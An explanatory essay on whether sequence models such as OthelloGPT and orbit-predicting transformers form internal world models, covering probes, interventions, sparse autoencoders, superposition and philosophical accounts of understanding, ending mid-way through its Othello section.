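# Do sequence models represent the world? Checking claims of understanding by looking at mechanisms

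## Sequence models and the tools for looking inside them

A sequence model is a neural network trained to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Large language models are the most familiar example, and their items are words or fragments of words. The same training works on other sequences, such as the moves of a game or the turns of a taxi ride. Training gives the network no separate information about the subject of the sequence. Yet trained networks often produce outputs that one would expect only from something that understands the subject, and researchers disagree about whether the networks do understand it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to settle such disagreements by studying how a network's internal parts produce its outputs.

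### A disagreement about a board game

In Othello, two players, one playing black and the other white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player places a disc, every enemy disc in a straight line between it and another of that player's discs flips to that player's colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of moves, such as D3 and C5, with no information about the board or the rules. Its vocabulary has 60 items, one for each square on which a player can move. The training games consist of random legal moves, so they contain no strategy to learn.

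Suppose that after training, the network's predicted moves are nearly always legal. One explanation is that the network has learned to work out the state of the board. Legality depends on the colours of the discs, and the colours depend on the whole history of flips, so a predictor that is nearly always right presumably has to keep track of them. The other explanation is that the network has learned which moves tend to follow which. Each move fills the square it names and discs never leave the board, so the list of moves gives the occupied squares without any information about colour. "Pick an empty square next to an occupied one" is already a decent rule, and many such rules, refined by statistics on common continuations, might predict legal moves very well.

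More testing of the outputs does not settle whether the Othello network represents the board or relies on a collection of rules. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one through features that generalise and the other through brittle shortcuts. Any test covers finitely many games, so a longer test eliminates some collections of rules but leaves others that could still fail on a kind of position it did not contain. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) therefore examined the inside of the network and reported evidence of a board representation with a causal link to the predicted moves.

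### Two senses of understanding

"Understanding" can refer here to a model's understanding of a domain or to our understanding of the model, and the two are easy to confuse. An understanding claim is a statement that a model understands some domain, such as that the Othello network understands Othello. A mechanistic account is our explanation of how a network computes something in terms of its parts.

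A model's understanding of a game and people's understanding of the model can each exist without the other. If a program stored every game of Othello in a giant table and looked up the continuation, anyone could fully explain its mechanism, and that explanation would be the best argument against the claim that the program understands Othello. Or a network might track every disc in a form that nobody has yet found. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They also allow that some units of information in a network may have no natural description in human terms.

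The two senses are connected because a mechanistic account can be evidence for or against a claim of understanding. Researchers usually look for a world model, which is an internal representation of a domain's states, and of how they change, that the network uses to produce its outputs. A state is the condition of the domain at one moment, such as a board position or a street corner. A mechanistic account can provide this evidence even if it is incomplete. For example, researchers could show that an Othello network keeps track of the discs and relies on that information, even if they didn't know what most of its neurons do.

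### How a transformer processes a sequence

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. OthelloGPT is a small transformer with eight layers and is convenient to study.

Each item of the sequence is a token. The network first turns every token into a vector, in this case a list of 512 numbers, and adds information about its position. From then on there is one running vector per position, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer does this in two steps. If h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, then

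h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. (This leaves out a rescaling step.) Since layers only ever add, the vector at the end of OthelloGPT is the starting vector plus sixteen contributions, eight from attention and eight from the MLPs. This is a gift to anyone who wants to take the computation apart.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, eight in OthelloGPT. A head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and each earlier one, which gives one score per position. The head scales these scores, and a function called softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Scaled scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.88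 and 0.12. The head then computes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The vector for the twentieth move can therefore include information about the seventh.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. In the original transformer, this function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The entries of the longer list are called neurons.

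After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the 60 logits into 60 probabilities. Language models do the same on a larger scale. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. Training adjusts the matrices, whose entries are the weights, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. After training, the weights stay fixed. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations, and researchers mostly look for a representation of the board in these.

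### Features and circuits

People can't interpret a list of 512 activations just by reading it, so they need units in which to describe it. The most influential proposal is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. It makes three claims, which it labels speculative. The first is that the basic units of a network are features, and that these correspond to directions in the space of activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, for which the paper had only anecdotal evidence, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

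Their standard example of a feature is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge in one orientation. They tested this in several ways. When they generated images to excite the neuron as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated images that had excited it, its response faded and the detector for the next orientation responded more strongly. They also set weights by hand, following their account of how the detector works, and the result behaved much like the original.

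A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out an identifiable computation. In one circuit that Olah and colleagues describe, a car detector draws on earlier features for windows in the upper part of its field and for wheels in the lower part. One attraction of circuits is that claims about them can be shown to be wrong, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

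The same work found that some neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. In the layer after the clean car detector, the network spreads the car feature across several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs.

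Later authors use "feature" somewhat more loosely. Barez and colleagues count any geometric structure in activation space as a feature if it both predicts a concept and causally affects how that concept is expressed. They treat the idea that features are straight directions as a useful approximation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also notes that some features are more complicated than single directions. Directions are still the place to begin in most cases where researchers have looked for world models.

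### Three features in two dimensions

The proposed explanation for why a network would mix cars with dogs is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely. Its model compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then approximates the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants.

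Three features can't all have directions at right angles to each other in only two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) and b set to zero. The model stores a set of features by adding their directions. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored point and that feature's direction, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero.

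| Features present | Stored point | Raw read-out of features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. The overlap produces false readings of −0.5 for the other two, but the ReLU removes them. When two features are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. These errors are called interference, and whether they matter depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is present in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 0.7 per cent, so the triangle goes wrong on only those inputs. A network that gave two features a dimension each and dropped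 the third would go wrong on 5 per cent. If each feature is present half the time, both networks go wrong on half of all inputs.

The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained follow this logic. When features were active all the time, the network kept the most important ones at right angles to each other and discarded the rest. As features became rarer, it packed in more of them. In two dimensions, it arranged five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, in a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU did not pack in extra features.

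The triangle also shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. If we treat the first coordinate as a neuron, its value is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for either of the others, so the neuron has no single meaning, although each of the three directions does. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, and researchers still dispute whether superposition explains what they see in large language models.

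### Four tools

The first tool is the probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To look for the colour of square D4, a researcher runs the network on many games, records the residual stream at some layer, labels each recording with the true colour, and fits the probe to the labels. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If it predicts the colour well on games outside its training data, the colour can be read from the activations at that layer.

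However, a powerful enough probe may have computed the answer itself. To guard against this, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and seeing how much worse it does. Keeping the probe simple is another safeguard. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent.

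Testing whether a network uses a piece of information requires an intervention, a deliberate change to activations during a run. The researcher replaces the activations of one part of the network, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how much the output changes, often as a change in the gap between two logits. The replacement may come from a run on a different input, which is called activation patching. It may also be zero or an average, which makes the intervention an ablation, the removal of a part or feature. A researcher can also ablate a single direction. For example, if the activations are (3, 4) and a probe reads along (1, 0), ablating that direction leaves (0, 4), which removes what the probe was reading and keeps the rest unchanged.

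In real networks, the cut is seldom this clean. It may leave traces of the property behind or damage neighbouring properties, which is a problem when features overlap as in the triangle. An intervention can therefore show that the output depends on what was changed, but not that only the intended property was changed. An unchanged output may only mean that a second pathway carries the same information.

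Probes and ablations of this kind require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. Training penalises two things, the gap between the original activations h and their reconstruction ĥ, and the total strength of the entries z used:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

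The number λ sets how strongly the penalty favours short descriptions. A dictionary eight times as wide as OthelloGPT's residual stream would have 4,096 entries, with perhaps a few dozen active at once. The triangle shows why this might work. As long as features are rare, most stored points lie on one of three rays from the origin. Favouring short descriptions should reveal those rays, which looking at the two axes would not. The researcher then names an entry after inspecting the inputs that activate it most.

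The name given to each dictionary entry is a human guess. A specific entry can absorb part of a general one, and different training runs can yield different entries. Dictionary methods can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition to undo, as Barez and colleagues note, so finding such features does not establish that the network stores them in superposition. A sparse autoencoder can find features nobody thought to look for, but interventions are needed to show that the network uses them as units of computation.

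The fourth tool, the logit lens, needs no training. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the output matrix, as if that layer were the last, which gives a provisional prediction for every layer. In GPT-2, the earliest layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right type, and the later ones gave something close to the final answer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one intermediate layer favoured "oreceptor" before the prediction settled on the correct "oregressive" in later layers.

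The logit lens relies on the middle layers using the same format as the last layer, and some do not. Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found that it gave no plausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In an example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, they could interpret nothing before layer 21. Their tuned lens, which first passes each layer through a learned translation, produced readable predictions where the logit lens had failed. However, the translation is trained to match the model's final answer, so it may skip intermediate steps.

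Even with translation, the logit lens shows only what a layer would predict if it were the last, so it cannot show information that has no counterpart in the output vocabulary. When GPT-2 had to repeat the rare word "plasma" from earlier in a text, the lens showed the word at the final position only in the last layers, although the network must have carried some record of it all along. This restriction is severe for a network that plays Othello, because its 60 tokens are all moves and none of them means "D4 is white".

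## What has to be shown before a model counts as representing the world

Probes and interventions give researchers facts about a model's activations. Concluding from those facts that the model understands something takes a further argument, and people often disagree about that argument more than about the facts. Suppose a probe reads the colour of the disc on D4 from OthelloGPT's activations almost perfectly. This is good evidence of understanding if understanding Othello means keeping track of the board, but no evidence if it means knowing what a game is and wanting to win. The dispute is easier to settle if each side states a claim that some finding about the network's mechanism could contradict.

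### A formal definition of a world model

Researchers use the term "world model" for different things. In *World Models* (2018), it means a large network that learns a compressed representation of a game environment, which a small second network uses to choose actions. The designers built that world model in, but with a sequence model, researchers have to find out whether there is one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who had all worked on *Emergent World Representations*, proposed a definition for this case in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025).

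Their definition starts with a world W, such as all possible Othello games. An observation function α turns a state of the world w into the input x that the network receives, here a list of moves. We can cut the network at some layer into two parts. The part f₁ turns the input into the activations z at that layer, and f₂ turns those activations into the output. The activations contain a world model M if there is a function φ from the world to M and a function g from the activations to M such that, at least approximately,

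φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

In the Othello case, M could be a list of what is on each square, φ the act of looking at the board, and g a probe. The equation holds if looking at the board gives the same answer as running the network on the moves and applying the probe.

Without restrictions, this definition is empty, because we could pick any g and let φ be whatever comes out. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from a class of simple functions chosen beforehand. For g, this usually means linear functions, and for φ, it may mean anything a person could readily describe. They also add conditions that exclude trivial cases and separate weaker claims from stronger ones. In the table, s stands for a simple function, a for some aspect of the output that varies, and ψ for a function of M alone.

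| Condition | Formal requirement | What it excludes in Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No s gives s(x) = g(f₁(x)) | A map of occupied squares, which a linear probe could read from the moves themselves |
| Emergent | No s gives s(f₂(z)) = g(z) | A map of the legal moves, which is the network's output anyway |
| Causal | a(f₂(z)) = ψ(g(z)) | A record of the board that later layers ignore |
| Causally complete | f₂(z) = ψ(g(z)) | A record of the board that later layers combine with separate rules of thumb |

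Li and colleagues' example of a causal but incomplete world model comes from a 2017 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing that neuron at one made the network write positive text, and fixing it at zero made it write negative text. But a reviewer's mood doesn't determine the next letter, so the neuron could never account for the whole output. For general language models, Li and colleagues expect at most "local" world models, which hold for only some inputs.

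The "learned" condition excludes structure that was already in the data. Counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of relations such as that between a country and its capital, so a probe that finds geography in a language model may be detecting something the training text already contained. A similar problem arises with physical systems. Floris Takens proved that a long enough run of measurements of a single quantity usually contains a distorted copy of the whole system's state. Anyone who looks for physics in a network trained on trajectories therefore has to show that the network did more than pass its input along.

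The definition covers states but not how actions change them, which a full world model would also need to represent. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) proposes a different definition based on latent variables, the hidden quantities that generate the data. I think the main advantage of Li and colleagues' definition is practical, because each row of the table corresponds to an experiment that could fail.

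### Correspondence and use

Philosophers of mind have arrived at similar conditions by different reasoning. Many hold that some representations work like maps, through structural correspondence, in which internal states are paired with outside things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other strongly, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the surroundings.

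Correspondence alone doesn't show that a model represents the world, because with enough internal states to choose from, some relation among them will match almost any structure. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that a correspondence can help determine what a representation is about only if the system uses it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this idea to language models and divides it into two requirements, causal sensitivity and success relevance.

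Causal sensitivity means that later processing responds to the internal relations in question. The shades of neurons might happen to match some ordering of objects in the room, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. Interventions test for causal sensitivity directly. Williams describes an experiment that extracted the vector a language model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The model's answers evidently depend on that relation between vectors at least some of the time.

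Success relevance means that the system does well at its task because its internal structure matches the outside one. This is harder to establish for a language model. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the activations for colour words in several models partly mirror the similarities between the colours. However, words for similar colours also appear in similar sentences. The model may rely only on the match with word use, and the match with colour may be a side effect. An intervention could show that the model uses the distances between its colour vectors, but that result would fit either explanation.

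Williams suggests that what a model represents depends on what counts as success for it. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Next-token prediction rewards only the likely word, whereas later training on human ratings can reward the correct one. So what a language model's representation is about may depend partly on how people trained it, in which case its weights alone would not determine it. OthelloGPT mostly avoids this difficulty, because the legal moves follow from the board rather than from what people write about Othello.

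### Three kinds of understanding and a lower threshold

A world model in either of these senses could be anything from one useful variable to a full theory of the domain. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sort the possibilities into three tiers. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and they match each tier to a kind of internal organisation.

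Conceptual understanding, the lowest tier, means that the network has a feature that connects many different appearances of one thing. The main example is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it, and it responds most strongly only when the bridge is present. State-of-the-world understanding adds contingent facts. For example, the network links its feature for Michael Jordan to its feature for basketball players, and it updates such links when the input reports a change. Principled understanding means that a compact circuit generates many facts that the network would otherwise have to memorise. The evidence would be a network that switches during training from memorising cases to using a general method and becomes simpler as it does so. Researchers have seen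 this in small networks and call it grokking.

In Othello, the three tiers can be tested separately, and a network could pass the first two tests but fail the third. A direction that represents "D4 is white" would count as a concept. A set of such directions that stays correct as discs flip would track the state of the world. Principled understanding would require something like a single circuit for flipping discs that works along every line of the board.

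When researchers fixed the bridge feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model exploits the feature. The experiment does show that the feature can affect the output. But the activation was far outside its usual range and the resulting answers were false, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the feature helps the model give true answers in normal use, which is what success relevance requires.

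*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets a lower threshold. On this account, a system understands a property of a target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, is connected to the target by stable "bridge principles", and supports reliable predictions of the property. A regularity is real if describing it takes less space than listing the data and it allows predictions well above chance. Pure memorisation therefore gives no understanding, and any understanding beyond that is a matter of degree.

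Beckmann and Queloz reserve their highest tier for compact circuits, but Freeborn allows that a collection of local rules can amount to some understanding, provided the rules compress the data. Freeborn expects most deep learning systems to have this kind of understanding and calls the idea the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a system's internal variables don't correspond to the natural variables of the domain, and its competence consists of many fragments that each work locally. This would explain why the same system can succeed at impressive tasks and fail at easy ones. Freeborn leaves language models aside because one would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

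### Which objections a mechanism could answer

Some critics think all of this misses the point. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The replies are good, but the person understands none of them. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a version aimed at language models, which Williams retells. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of the speakers. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the word with a coconut. Bender and Koller argue that meaning links words to something outside language, including what speakers intend, and that text alone doesn't supply that link.

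Evidence can test part of the octopus argument. Finding internal structures that track the situation a text describes, and that the model uses to answer, would count against the claim that learning from text produces only a vast memory of which signals follow which. It would not affect the principle that meaning requires contact with the world, because someone who holds that principle can accept any amount of internal structure. Changes to the model's inputs or training, such as adding cameras, human feedback or a robot body, would be more relevant to that principle. Finding internal structure has even less bearing on Searle's argument, because the rulebook could contain a complete and constantly updated model of the world, and the person in the room would still not understand Chinese.

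Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies AI and complex systems, is sceptical for a different reason. On her view, understanding depends on compact causal models that people can apply to new situations, and a large collection of special-purpose rules can't replace them even if it predicts well. Mechanistic evidence can strengthen or weaken this objection, since the dispute is about what the network computes. For example, researchers have found evidence of such rules in OthelloGPT, whereas grokking looks more like the discovery of a compact method. But no experiment can determine how compact a set of rules must be to count as a model.

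### A network that predicts orbits

Mitchell's distinction would matter little if a network that predicted well enough always had the right model inside. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with planetary orbits. Kepler could predict planetary positions very well from the geometry of ellipses, but Newton's laws also explained the ellipses and applied to other problems. The paper examines whether a network that predicts orbits has made the step from Kepler to Newton.

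They simulated solar systems with up to ten planets and recorded the coordinates of every body at intervals of either one week or six months. This produced 10 million sequences of 1,000 observations each. They turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet stays where it is.

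They tested what the network had learned by studying how it generalised on a new task with very little data, rather than by looking at its activations. Any finite set of examples is compatible with many functions, so a learner has to favour some over others, a preference called its inductive bias. A network that organises its inputs by their Newtonian state (relative positions, relative velocities and masses) should favour functions of that state.

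A simpler case that they also tested makes the procedure easier to follow. A walker moves left or right along five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the trained network on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and computed two scores:

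respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Both scores are rescaled so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. The transformer made a legal step its top prediction every time, but scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it.

The orbit version of the test used continuous quantities. Its labels were linear functions of the Newtonian state, and it compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state directly. If the network generalised from the state, it should have given similar outputs wherever the oracle did. Instead, it often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

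Vafa and colleagues then turned to gravity itself. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on 1 per cent of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to summarise its predictions. Five samples of the predictions produced five formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and another sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance at all. When they applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

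The oracle rules out a weak formula search as the explanation, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the oracle received the masses and the network did not. A planet's own mass barely affects its path, so nobody could work out the strength of the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search still returned a wrong formula, m₁/eʳ. The missing masses are less able to explain the poor force vectors, because the force always points from the planet to the star and the input contains both positions.

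I would put less weight on the five different formulas, which Vafa and colleagues interpret as different laws for different samples. If the predictions followed no simple formula, the search would fit a different one to each sample by chance. The formulas are still evidence that the model hasn't learned Newton's law, but not that it has learned five others. A low state score also doesn't show that a network has learned nothing useful about the state. On Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet after both were fine-tuned to say which player had more discs, the one trained on games was right 96 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent.

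### Newton, Kepler or neither

The orbit study shows that accurate forecasts are not enough to support the claim that a network has learned Newtonian mechanics. It doesn't show what the network learned instead, because its test for inductive bias also measures behaviour. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked for an answer in the activations.

Vafa and colleagues had divided coordinates into 7,000 separate bins, so the network had to learn from data which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues first checked how well it had done so by fitting a linear probe to the embeddings, the vectors that the network assigns to the bins. The best direction accounted for only about 86 per cent of the variation in true position, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network with such imprecise positions would have trouble computing the distances that gravity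 depends on.

Liu and colleagues then trained their own transformers on simpler data, the continuous coordinates of a single planet orbiting a fixed star. They added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up, and they varied how many past positions the network could use. With a window of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 (1 would be perfect), but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. With a window of two positions, the probes recovered the force at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the networks with long windows Keplerian and those with short windows Newtonian, and they found that the Keplerian networks made better forecasts.

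The effect of the short window makes sense from the physics. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² · force / mass

A network that receives only the last two positions has everything on the right-hand side except the force, so it has to compute something close to the force to predict at all. This makes the Newtonian result less surprising, and close to the kind of case that the "emergent" condition excludes. With a longer window, the network can fit an ellipse instead. The ellipse is also a fact about the world, so a network that represents it could have a world model by Li and colleagues' definition, though it would not be Newton's model. A claim of understanding therefore has to name the states that the model is supposed to represent.

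Liu and colleagues tested only the embeddings of the original orbit network, so their results don't show that it fits ellipses. They examined their own networks only with probes, so they haven't shown whether those networks use the force or the ellipse. A research summary by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a stricter approach with transformers trained on oscillators. Researchers there combined two correlational tests with two causal ones and concluded that the networks compute the matrix exponential, a standard method for such problems.

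Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried to add the physics during training. They returned to a transformer that predicts binned coordinates and also trained it to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Across three training runs, the average squared error of its long forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units, even though it did not use the extra readout while forecasting. Part of the gain may come from the extra information in the labels. When both versions received the velocities and masses as inputs, the error was 0.23 without the angular momentum training and 0.14 with it, and the version with it had the lower error in only three of five runs.

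In a version that predicted positions relative to the star, they also trained the network's representation of each planet to change in step with the planet's movement. Forecast errors fell from 0.20 to 0.14, but the angular momentum of the predicted orbits, which the laws of mechanics require to stay constant, drifted more, from 0.45 to 0.73 on their scale. The same network did best when they fine-tuned it on 25 known forces per orbit, in a test that used one training run. The directions of its predicted forces had an average cosine of 0.54 with the true ones, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. A cosine of 1 would mean that every predicted force pointed at the star.

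## Othello-GPT and the board it was never shown

An Othello board has 64 squares, each empty, black or white, so researchers can check exactly whether a network's activations match it, whereas the positions of planets are continuous and a network can only approximate them. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, describes two studies of Othello-GPT as perhaps the most widely cited evidence that world models can emerge from training on sequences. Later work has traced parts of the computation to single neurons, and its findings have started a dispute about whether "world model" is the right name for what the network learned.

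### Reading a board from a list of moves

Othello starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A player who cannot flip any discs has to pass, and the player with more discs at the end wins. For *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and others trained OthelloGPT, a network with about 25 million parameters, on 20 million random games. The squares A4 and H6 were the 4th and 58th words in its vocabulary, and nothing in the input indicated that B4 is next to C4. On new games, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

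Li's team first ruled out the possibility that the network had memorised whole games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the team trained another network on 20 million games that never began with one of them, C5. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The new network's error rate on the excluded games was only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers, in per cent. The championship network learned from games between human experts.

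| Probe | Untrained network | Championship network | Random-game network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Non-linear, with one hidden layer | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

Mitchell was not impressed by these results at first, because the non-linear probe might have computed the board from a compressed copy of the move list. The untrained network partly answers this objection. Its activations also preserve a good deal of information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe recovered little of the board from them. But training might have made the move list easier to decode.

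### Editing the board

Li's team also tested whether the network uses what the probe reads. They chose a square and altered the activations until the probe reported something else on it. If x is the activation vector and L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, each step of the edit is

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

where α sets the size of the step. They edited the activations at the latest move, beginning in the middle of the network and repeating the edit at each later layer. One example illustrates why repetition helped. After the first edit, the next layer restored the disc's true colour, presumably by drawing again on the earlier moves, whose activations had not changed.

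The score for an edit is the number of errors in the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. An error is either an illegal move included in those predictions or a legal move missing from them. Judged against the altered board, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On a second set of 1,000 boards, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

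The unreachable boards are the harder test because no training game leads to them. A network that matched move lists to remembered continuations would have nothing to retrieve, but the edited network still predicted the moves that the rules would allow on those boards.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes reached 99 per cent accuracy by the middle layers and peaked at 99.6 per cent.

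The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but the choice between them matters because converting one into the other requires a multiplication. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of a disc is then m × p, where +1 means black.

| To move | Disc | m | p | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
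| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | a + b + k |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 | −a − b + k |
| Black | White | −1 | +1 | −a + b + k |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | a − b + k |

A linear probe can only compute a score of the form a·m + b·p + k. To recognise colour, it would need positive scores in the first two rows and negative scores in the last two. But each of these pairs adds up to 2k, which cannot be both positive and negative. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication, which is why the non-linear probes worked.

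This also explains why the linear colour probes did so badly. On average, about 53 per cent of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 per cent of the time, which is close to the accuracy both studies measured.

The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task better than "black" and "white". My move is legal if a line from the empty square crosses one or more of your discs and ends at one of mine. With black and white, the network would need two versions of every rule like this. Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning that labels that seem natural to a person may not be natural for the model.

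The linear result largely answers Mitchell's objection, because a linear probe is too weak to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. Mitchell reports trying, with collaborators, to disprove the finding and failing. The linear result also made it simpler to edit the model's representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, instead of using repeated optimisation. Average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 for flipped discs, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

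### How the network fills in the squares

The residual stream is a sum of contributions from each attention head and MLP, so a linear reading of it can be split into the part each one contributes. Nanda and colleagues used this to find out which heads and MLPs produce the model's representation of the board.

Empty squares are easy to track because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Attention heads in the first layer copy earlier moves to the current position in the sequence. For each square played, their output points roughly opposite to that square's "empty" direction (average cosine −0.86). A probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8 per cent accuracy before these heads and 98.9 per cent after them. Some heads attend only to every second move, so they collect one player's moves.

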